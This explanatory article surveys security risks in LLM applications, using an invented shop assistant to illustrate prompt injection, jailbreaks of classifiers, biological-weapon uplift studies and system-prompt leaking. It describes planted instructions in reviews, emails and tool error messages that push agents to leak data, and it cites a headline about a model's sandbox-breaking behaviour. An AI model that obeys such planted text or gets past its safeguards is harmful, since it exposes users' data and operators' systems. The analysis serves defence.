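# Layers of risk in LLM applications: guardrail bypass, data disclosure and code execution

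## What an LLM application consists of and how its failures are layered

An LLM application is software that sends text to a large language model (LLM) and uses the model's output. The model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Customer-service chatbots, coding assistants and tools that summarise email are all LLM applications, but the software around the model differs a great deal. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, distinguishes chatbots, where a person types straight to the model, from integrated applications, where other software writes the query on the person's behalf, and from agents, which use the model's output to choose and carry out actions.

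Attacks on LLM applications differ in depth, meaning how much of the system they give the attacker. An attack may produce text the developers prohibited, leak private data, or even run a program of the attacker's choosing on the underlying computer. The wording of an attack is a poor guide to its outcome, because much depends on what the developers have connected to the model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) observe in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that a string that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database.

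### From the customer's message to the host

Take an invented online shop with a support assistant. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for the money back.

The application places this message after a system prompt, the standing instructions in which the shop's developers describe the assistant's job, its tone and the refund rules. At this point the customer's words cross a trust boundary, where data passes between parts of a system that have different rights. Anyone on the internet can write in the chat window, but only the developers can write the system prompt.

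Next, the application searches the shop's documents for passages about kettles and refunds and adds the best matches to the text, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The shop's staff wrote some of those passages, but if the search also covers product reviews, strangers wrote others. The strangers' text then crosses a trust boundary, even though it looks like reference material.

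The model then turns the whole text into output, which may be a reply or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request, with a function name and arguments, that the application carries out. In the kettle case it would probably be a request for the order record. Ordinary code runs the lookup and adds the result to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks this loop into six steps, from receiving the prompts to returning the tool's result, and an agent may repeat it many times. The loop crosses a trust boundary when text that nobody at the shop wrote becomes an action with the shop's authority, and again when whatever the tool fetched becomes part of the model's input.

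Before the reply reaches the customer, an output filter may check it for forbidden content. Guardrails are measures meant to keep a model's behaviour within set limits, and they include this filter, refusal training and the system prompt's instructions. The customer's browser then renders the reply. This step is also a trust boundary, because a link or image address in the reply can make the browser contact someone else's server.

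Filters cover only some of these crossings. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* describes how Rein Security examined a real shopping assistant in March 2026. The retailer had added a check to the chat window to keep conversations about shopping, but the app's search field fed the same assistant with weaker checks. Rein also argued that a filter on the model's input and output text cannot inspect the tool calls and retrievals in between. Rein did not name the retailer, so outsiders cannot check the details, but the argument about filters holds for any application built this way.

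Some assistants also have a code interpreter, a tool that runs programs the model writes. The shop might add one to calculate partial refunds on orders with several vouchers. These programs run on a host, the computer that executes the application or the code it runs. Careful developers separate the programs from the host with a sandbox, an environment that restricts the files, network and credentials the programs can reach. The edge of the sandbox is the last trust boundary on the path.

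An LLM application should protect its model's weights from tampering but should not trust the model's output. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, count the weights among the components whose compromise would undermine the whole system, yet they treat the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs checking before anything executes it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) puts the tools and the software that runs them inside the application's trust boundary and leaves the model outside. These positions are compatible because an attacker can influence the model's output without tampering with its weights. In the threat model of *Capability Gates*, the attacker controls content the model processes, such as a support ticket or a product description, but never code, and acts only through the model's output.

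### One channel for instructions and data

That kind of attack is possible because the model's input has no enforced separation between its parts. Developers build the input from a template, which is fixed text with slots for the customer's message and the retrieved passages. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) describes the result as one flat stream of tokens, in which only text marks the boundary between instruction and data.

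Engineers have already solved a similar problem in databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of the database language SQL into a web form, a careless program pastes it into a query, and the database executes it. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the structure of the query first and supplying the user's values separately, so the database cannot parse a value as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) places attacks on LLM input in the same family but explains that the fix does not carry over, because natural language lacks the grammar that separates code from data in SQL, and training pushes models to follow instructions wherever they appear. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the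 comparison itself dangerous because it leads engineers to expect an equally complete fix for a system that only computes a next token.

Model developers wrap each part of the input in tags that mark its role, such as system, user or tool, and train the model to give system text the most authority and to treat tool text as information only. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these tags determine which role the model internally assigns to text. They trained classifiers on the model's internal activations, using identical passages that differed only in their tags, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of a tag. Then they applied the classifiers to text whose style and tag disagreed. In one model, text in the style of a user's message but with a tool tag registered as 88% user and 9% tool. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents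 leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This is a correlation, but the confusion was measurable before the model generated any tokens, which makes it decent evidence about the mechanism.

Could better training close the gap entirely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, prove that it cannot do so with certainty in models that process trusted and untrusted text through one shared representation. Part of the proof is a standard statistical result. Suppose an ideal detector examines a piece of the model's internal representation and must say whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. Its lowest possible error rate is

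$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions lie, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At a TV of 0.98 even the ideal detector errs 1% of the time. The rest of the argument is that untrusted text feeds into the same computation that yields refusals and tool calls, and that no finite amount of training can certify the model's behaviour over an unlimited number of ways to encode the same content.

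The theorem has a limited scope. The overlap is certain for single tokens, since the word "the" maps to the same vector whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not derive, an overlap for the context-dependent representations that drive the output. The result also rules out a guarantee but does not show how often attacks succeed, and it does not apply where a mechanism outside the model authorises the tool calls.

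Attack success rates depend heavily on the setting. For Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026 that Anthropic has since superseded, VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. Resistance has since improved, and Anthropic reports that its later Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. However, an attacker who can easily retry needs only one success, so a low average success rate is a poor measure of the risk from repeated attempts.

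### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as an instruction. According to *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024), a team at the company Preamble found the weakness and reported it to OpenAI in May 2022, and the programmer Simon Willison named it later that year.

A prompt injection is direct if the user types it. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), gives the example of an attacker who tells a customer-support chatbot to ignore its guidelines, query private data stores and send emails.

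Prompt injection is indirect if the instructions arrive in a document, web page or message. David C's example is a recruiter's assistant that scores CVs, and an applicant who never uses the assistant but hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. Tool results can carry such instructions too. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 a developer found Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool returning error messages with instructions for AI agents. The messages asked the agent to send back the computer's login name, its public IP address, the agent's own operating instructions and other details. Alibaba described this as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop sending such prompts. There is no evidence that any agent complied. The developer's checks pointed to Alibaba's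 genuine servers as the source, so verifying the source would not have helped. Agents should not take orders from a tool result even when it is authentic.

Guardrail bypass means getting a model to produce or do what its guardrails were meant to prevent. It is commonly called a "jailbreak" when a user does it to the model's safety rules. Many people use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, but the distinction is useful. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang treat jailbreaking as one possible goal of an injection, alongside data theft and the misuse of tools.

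The definition also leaves open who counts as untrusted. Wang and colleagues class the user's prompt as trusted input and tool results as untrusted, yet 17 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed concern malicious input from users. Whether the user should count as trusted depends on whom the application serves. An email assistant works for the person typing, whereas the shop's assistant works for the shop and may receive messages from anybody.

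### Sorting failures by what the attacker gains

Prompt injection is a method of attack, and it does not determine what the attacker gains. The best-known list of risks in the field, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, includes both attack methods and consequences. OWASP (2026) published the current version in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists prompt injection first and sensitive information disclosure, which is a consequence, second. Excessive agency is third, and it is a design mistake in which developers give the model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that injection would not make the list if OWASP ranked risks by recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that defenders fight injection hard, so fewer clean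 cases reach public databases. The mix of categories may also contribute, since an incident that began with an injection can easily be recorded as a data leak.

Sorting by what the defender loses gives three layers:

- Control over output. This is guardrail bypass: the model produces text outside the limits that its developers or the shop set.
- Confidentiality of data. This is data disclosure: information reaches someone who is not entitled to it.
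- Control of a computer. This is code execution: a program that the attacker chose runs on the host or in a sandbox on it.

Harmful tool calls fall between data disclosure and code execution. Unlike reading a record, issuing a refund changes something in the world. But the attacker can call only the functions that the developers exposed, with arguments those functions accept. With code execution, the attacker is limited only by the sandbox, if there is one. Harmful tool calls vary widely in severity, because tools include both functions that open support tickets and functions that pay out money.

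Other taxonomies sort failures differently. The framework in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024) sorts risks by component (input, model, toolchain, output), which helps an engineer find what to repair but gives little idea of the damage. Rehberger sorts injections by confidentiality, integrity and availability, but the three layers do not fully cover availability. An injection that makes an assistant refuse every further request, or sends it into an expensive loop of tool calls, can cost the operator money without disclosing anything or running foreign code.

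### The same message in four shop assistants

The shop could build its support assistant in four configurations, each adding to the abilities of the one before. The first only chats, drawing on help pages and product reviews. The second can also read customer orders, the third can issue refunds, and the fourth can run Python programs. An attacker might write a message telling the assistant to ignore the shop's instructions and do whatever it can for the attacker. David C's rule for estimating the result is to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools. The table applies this rule to an attacker who types the message into the chat and to one who plants it in a product review that the assistant retrieves while serving someone else.

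| Configuration | The attacker is the customer in the chat | The attacker's text reaches another customer's chat |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Forbidden or off-topic text on the attacker's own screen; the contents of the system prompt | False advice or a scam contact, under the shop's name |
| Reads orders | Other customers' orders, if the lookup has shop-wide rights | The victim's address and purchases, if the reply or a tool can carry them out |
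| Issues refunds | Money the shop does not owe | A refund on the victim's order, paid to the attacker if the tool accepts any destination |
| Runs Python | A program of the attacker's choice, with whatever the sandbox leaves in reach | The same, during a session that belongs to the victim |

The harm from each attack depends on what the tools are allowed to do. If the order lookup returns only the logged-in customer's records, an attacker in the chat can read only their own orders. This restriction doesn't help against the planted review, because the victim's session is entitled to the victim's orders, so the defence has to stop the data from leaving. Restricting refunds to the card used for the purchase has nearly the opposite effect. It removes the profit from the planted review, but a dishonest customer can still collect an undeserved refund on a working kettle.

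### Attackers who are users and attackers who target users

Severity means how much harm a failure can do, given who is affected and what can be reached. It depends on the difference between those two columns, even before anyone scores a particular flaw.

When the attacker is the user, the operator often bears the loss. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* examines viral posts claiming that McDonald's support bot would debug software for free. A source familiar with the company's investigation said it had found no evidence of this. Had the story been true, McDonald's would have lost some computing time and suffered some embarrassment. A real and more troubling case involved Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus. Between late 2025 and early 2026, users got it to produce material unrelated to shopping, including a list of places to obtain dangerous chemicals. The text still went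 only to the person who had asked for it, so the harm depends on what that person does next and on whether a web search would have easily turned up the same information.

An attacker can steal from a user who has done nothing unusual. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* describes a flaw that the security firm Radware found in ChatGPT. It affected users who had connected ChatGPT to services such as Gmail. The user only had to ask ChatGPT to read an email containing instructions that a human reader would not see. The model could then follow those instructions and send private data to an outside server. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025.

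Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list refusal training, rate limits, output filtering and abuse monitoring as defences against a hostile user. For someone who controls outside content, they list labels that record where text came from, restrictions on sources, and least privilege, which means giving a component only the rights its task requires. A rate limit on the shop's chat window would slow down a customer who keeps trying new wordings, but it would do nothing about a single review that a thousand customers' sessions retrieve once each.

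Running Python blurs the distinction only if customers share a host, because a program that escapes one customer's session can then reach the others. If the shop instead starts a fresh sandbox for each customer and keeps all credentials out of it, a customer who runs code there gains little beyond free computing time. But code that a planted review triggers in another customer's sandbox can still read any order data loaded in that session.

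## Guardrail bypass

Some guardrails are harder to bypass than others, and they act at different points. Refusal training changes the model itself. System-prompt rules are text in the model's input. Classifiers are separate programs that check the model's input or output text.

### How each guardrail works and why it can fail

After its main training on text, a model will comply with almost any request. Developers then train it on examples of good and bad responses, which makes it more likely to help with ordinary requests and decline harmful ones. These are learned tendencies, and the program contains no list of forbidden topics.

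The same training also teaches the model to follow instructions and satisfy the user, which competes with this tendency. A question about the lethal dose of a painkiller could come from a nurse or a poisoner, and the model can judge only from the conversation. An attacker can exploit this by presenting a harmful request so that helping seems right. Recent models still have this problem. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does.

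Refusal training also covers fewer kinds of request than a model can understand. The model learns languages, formats and styles from a vast body of text, but its safety examples are far fewer. It may therefore understand and answer a harmful request that looks like nothing in those examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Claude model with no protective classifiers refused only 14% of a set of jailbreak attempts.

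System-prompt rules cost the shop almost nothing, and it can change them in a minute. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, both in single messages and in longer conversations. But the rules are vulnerable to the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured, and they cover only the cases their writer thought of.

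An input classifier examines a message before the model answers it. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) compares the open-source detectors LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff, which use several techniques. One is a language model trained to sort messages into attacks and harmless text. Another is a general-purpose model instructed to act as a security analyst. A third is similarity search, which converts the message into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to the lists for known attacks.

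A trained classifier can miss attacks unlike its training examples, and a similarity search can miss attacks unlike any in its database. The general-purpose analyst is vulnerable because it receives the attacker's text through the same channel as its own instructions. Gakh and Bahsi found a way to evade Rebuff's analyst and proposed a fix.

An output classifier checks what the model has written. This makes the attacker's job harder, because the attacker controls the input directly but the output only through the model. If a disguised request produces a plainly harmful answer, the classifier can still block the answer. However, some answers look harmless when the classifier checks them without the question.

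The simplest output check is a canary word, a unique string that developers hide in the system prompt. If it appears in a reply, the model is leaking its instructions. Gakh and Bahsi concluded that the canary checks in Vigil and Rebuff did not work well as implemented.

### Rare attacks and repeated attempts

Filters look worse in use than in the laboratory because attacks are rare. Suppose an application handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter flags 95% of the malicious conversations (its recall) and 0.5% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). The filter catches 95 attacks and misses 5, but it also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless conversations, so fewer than 2% of the flagged conversations are malicious.

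The developers can require stronger evidence before the filter flags a conversation, which reduces the 5,000 false alarms but lets more attacks through. They can also make each false alarm less disruptive, for example by sending flagged conversations to a slower, better filter instead of refusing them.

Laboratory tests can hide the problem. Gakh and Bahsi used 11,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts, which is a reasonable mix for measuring recall. But with 1,000 harmless prompts, the smallest nonzero false-positive rate they could observe is 0.1%, and at that rate the filter in the example would still flag about 1,000 innocent conversations.

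Now take one attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An attack that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once in 100 tries with probability $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Cutting the success rate to 0.1% lowers this probability to about 10%, but an attacker who automates 1,000 tries raises it back to about 63%.

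The formula is a useful warning about small percentages, but it doesn't reliably predict real success rates because real attempts are not independent. It would predict near-certain success over 200 attempts from VentureBeat's single-attempt figure for Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface. The measured rate was clearly lower, so every attempt evidently failed on some targets. An attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than the formula predicts, and an operator who closes suspicious accounts can limit the number of attempts.

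### Constitutional Classifiers

The best documented filters are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules describing permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues had a language model write example requests and answers for each category, then varied them using translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques. They trained an input classifier and an output classifier on the results. The variation is meant to address the coverage problem, and the permitted categories help keep the classifiers from blocking every mention of chemistry.

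Users expect to see an answer as the model writes it, so the output classifier must run before the answer is complete. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the application stops the answer.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of their classifier, with rewards of up to $15,000. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on the great majority of harmful questions in a field. They were given ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, no one got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, although participants did extract some harmful information. One report looked like a full success, but a programming error had let up to 128 tokens through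 after the classifier was triggered, so protection also depends on how quickly the application stops the output.

That early version refused far too many harmless requests. The team then trained an improved version, which refused over 95% of automatically generated attacks, compared with 14% without classifiers. It increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. These figures and the 3,000 hours of human attacks come from tests of different systems, though people often quote them together as if they described one.

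Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, later broke the two-classifier design. Each classifier checked only half of the conversation, so attackers could get past both by making each half look harmless. The team replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the question. It used 50% more compute than the old design.

To reduce compute, they placed a lightweight classifier in front of a more compute-intensive one. The first classifier checks all traffic and passes on only suspicious conversations, about 10% of the total. It can tolerate many false alarms because each one triggers a second check, not a refusal.

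The final version uses an even cheaper first stage, a linear probe. While a model writes, it computes large sets of internal numbers called activations. The probe reuses them to estimate the probability of harm at each token $t$:

$$p_t=\sigma(W^\top\psi_t+b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations, $W$ holds a learned weight for each one, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. For one mid-sized model, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

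The labels used to train the probe apply to whole conversations, but a harmful answer often has a harmless opening. Penalizing the probe for scoring that opening as harmless would train it to score harmless openings as harmful in other conversations too. The team therefore gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not cause an answer to be flagged.

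When the probe flags a conversation, a separate classifier examines it, and the system gives the two scores almost equal weight. The combination works better than either alone, partly because the two make different mistakes. The table gives Cunningham and colleagues' results. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that drew answers to more than five of the eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

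| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Refusals on real traffic | Classifier cost, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

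The first row shows a later build of the 2025 design with its own thresholds, so its refusal rate differs from the earlier figure. The fall in cost is the best-supported of these results. The robustness results rest on very few events. If the first and last systems were equally strong, a gap at least this favourable to the last one would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The attackers' questions and rewards also differed between rounds.

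Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the two-classifier cascade either, but outside experts later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The results of a bounty programme are therefore a lower limit on what determined experts can achieve.

### Outside tests and the filters of 2026

The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, attacks models from several developers. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government summary of the institute's findings, reports that every system tested could be bypassed in some way. The time needed for a jailbreak has risen, however. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's attack team, Davies (2025) compared models released six months apart and found an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours.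 This roughly matches the 40-fold difference in expert effort reported in the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Protection varied widely even within a single model. Davies needed about 5 hours to obtain help with biological misuse from one model, but only about 10 minutes to obtain other kinds of harmful content. He attributes robustness to effort and investment, such as separate classifiers, which he says developers concentrate on a few subjects. More capable models are not automatically safer, since scores on capability tests accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks.

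Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. This is unsurprising, since whoever runs one can leave out the classifiers and retrain the model.

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The institute shares its findings with the developers, so a bypass may stop working soon after its discovery.

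Anthropic's 2026 releases depend more on filters than its earlier ones did. In June the company released the same model with different safeguards as Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. If a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company tuned the classifiers cautiously, and they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

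This rate is far higher than the 0.05% in the table, though a session can contain many requests and the filters cover more topics. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi defended the choice, arguing that Anthropic would not have released this model to the public without the filters, so users would have gotten the weaker model all the time instead of 5% of the time. A false alarm also does less harm when it leads to a weaker answer instead of no answer.

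Anthropic has since reduced the false alarms. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company had cut biology blocks by about 85% while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing of Fable 5.2, released in November, the classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests than with Fable 5.1, and biology blocks fell by about 40%.

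Anthropic maintains that the filters are as robust as before. Its evidence for the earlier versions is encouraging but hard to compare with the institute's. Semafor's *Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use* quotes the company as saying that none of the hackers who tested Fable 5 got past its safeguards. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Neither statement includes a success rate, and the experience with the two-classifier cascade is a reason to doubt that a clean test result will last.

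### What the attacker gains

On its own, a bypass only produces text, usually in the attacker's own session. For example, a customer who gets a shop's AI assistant to write an insulting poem does not affect other customers' orders or conversations. Many bug-bounty programmes exclude jailbreaks, although Anthropic pays for universal ones. A bypass can also be one step in a longer attack on an assistant with tools.

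Attackers can use the model's text outside the session themselves, for instance by sending a fraudulent email that it wrote. A useful measure of the risk is how much the model added to what the attacker could already do. An insulting poem adds nothing, while the fraudulent email may save an hour's work. Even modest help with a weapon capable of killing thousands of people could matter.

A single forbidden answer is unlikely to give a non-expert substantial help. According to Sharma and colleagues, the information must be reliable, because a non-expert can't check it. The model must also help with nearly all of the steps and give specific detail instead of general knowledge. Their tests therefore concentrate on universal jailbreaks.

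A bypass can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one kind of jailbreak and to 49% under another. A non-expert would struggle to tell which answers were wrong. But the drop varies by jailbreak, and attackers have an incentive to look for one that reduces accuracy less.

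### Dangerous knowledge

Biological and chemical weapons are the main exception to the idea that a bypass which yields only text does little harm. Anthropic uses two thresholds to judge how much a model could contribute:

- CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy a weapon with potential for catastrophic damage.
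- CB-2 concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if it could replace the scarce experts whose absence is currently the main obstacle to developing them.

Anthropic conservatively treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but judges that it has not reached CB-2. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. It scored 0.58 on a test of virology questions with images, on which experts averaged 0.221.

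Human experts were less impressed. They rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights from a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, for help that saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

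The experts also found errors of scale, guesses presented as figures and overly optimistic plans. Users who knew how to challenge the model often caught these mistakes, while others carried them forward. A novice is therefore likely to gain less than an expert from the same answers.

An exercise on defending crops against an engineered disease points to the opposite conclusion. Anthropic and the consultancy Frontier Design Group paired biologists with people skilled in using language models. Teams with plant-disease specialists scored only marginally higher than teams with general microbiologists, and the graders could not reliably tell their work apart. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But the participants had doctorates or expertise in using models, and they wrote a plan without carrying it out.

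In November Anthropic again concluded that the newer Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Yet no team's plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but asks what result would have changed it, and doubts that the method would detect a sudden jump in advance.

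MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, fairly criticizes that evidence for depending on human-intensive evaluations. These evaluations are slow and involve few people, and a disagreement like the one between the chemists can leave a wide range of plausible conclusions.

If a model has CB-1 capabilities, its filters help keep them from the public. Anthropic's protections also include access controls, a bug bounty, a rapid response to new jailbreaks and security against theft of the model's weights. With these in place, the company considers the catastrophic risk low but not negligible. A successful universal jailbreak of Fable would give a stranger close to the access that Anthropic reserves for vetted biologists, without any breach of data or computers.

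### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices can turn such text into laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked through up to 39 four-hour sessions. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured roughly what someone would gain by getting past such filters.

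The tasks imitated making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless laboratory virus as the product. The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with model access did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Other measures suggest some benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also finished about six days sooner. People with model access got further in 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After the trial, the team combined results from all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with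 models slightly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it.

The models' mistakes were most obvious in the DNA task, where they often gave wrong sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video conveys manual technique better than text. Those who used the models most did no better at growing cells.

The main result makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models give novices a very large benefit, but it does not rule out a moderate one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and so few people succeeded that the trial lost much of its statistical power. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like this would have detected the effect only 36% of the time.

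The trial's results apply even less to current models, because participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, which developers have since replaced several times. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as a worst-case estimate. Better models could remove some of the obstacles they found, such as wrong DNA sequences. Practice at handling cells may be harder to replace, but the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found models up to 90% better than human experts at helping to troubleshoot laboratory experiments.

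The trial does show that test scores are a poor substitute for laboratory evidence. Models already outperformed experts on several biology benchmarks before it began, but novices with access to them mostly failed. The high virology scores of Mythos 5.1 therefore don't establish that a novice could use its answers successfully. Real weapons work would also be harder than the trial, which left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some tasks and did not require anyone to join the steps into one continuous project.

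The participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 850 over the trial. An attacker facing active filters would need a bypass that kept working across a similar number of questions, and each question would give the operator another chance to notice. But most questions in such a project concern ordinary skills, like keeping cells alive, and thousands of legitimate students ask about them too. A filter that blocks only openly dangerous requests would let these questions through, and blocking them all would also turn away the students.

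## Data disclosure

Data disclosure always has a victim, because the person or organisation the information concerns loses control of it. The text an attacker gets from a guardrail bypass usually belongs to nobody, since the model composes it from general knowledge.

An LLM application holds sensitive information in several places. The system prompt contains the developers' instructions, and the model's weights contain traces of the training data. Retrieval brings in documents and messages from connected accounts, and the servers store other users' conversations. Protecting one of these places rarely protects another. For instance, a permission check can protect a document, but not a sentence that the model has memorised.

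### The system prompt

The model reads the system prompt in the same stream of tokens as the user's message, so it can repeat, summarise or translate the prompt for the user. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) credits Perez and Ribeiro with identifying this "prompt leaking" in 2022. In 2023, The Verge published the secret rules of Microsoft's Bing chatbot and explained why it called itself Sydney.

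The damage depends on what the developers wrote. In the online shop, instructions about tone would be almost useless to an attacker. A dishonest customer who learned that the assistant refunds any item under £20 without asking for a photograph would know exactly what to claim. A leaked database password would be far worse, because an attacker might be able to access the database without the assistant.

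Filters are a weak defence against leaks of the system prompt. A filter that looks for a canary word planted in the prompt catches only replies containing that word, so it misses a summary of the prompt. It is safer to write the prompt as though customers will read it. The code that carries out tool calls can hold passwords and enforce refund limits, so a customer who knows a limit still cannot exceed it.

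### Memorised training data

Training adjusts the weights so that the model predicts its training text well. The model mostly learns general patterns, but it learns some passages almost word for word. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) defines memorisation loosely as a model giving unusually high probability to a particular training sequence. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce a memorised sequence. It is narrower than memorisation because a model can memorise a passage that no prompt will reliably bring out.

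If $p$ is the prompt and $y$ is a continuation of $\ell$ tokens, the probability that the model generates the whole continuation is

$$q(y \mid p)=\prod_{t=1}^{\ell} q(y_t \mid p, y_{<t})$$

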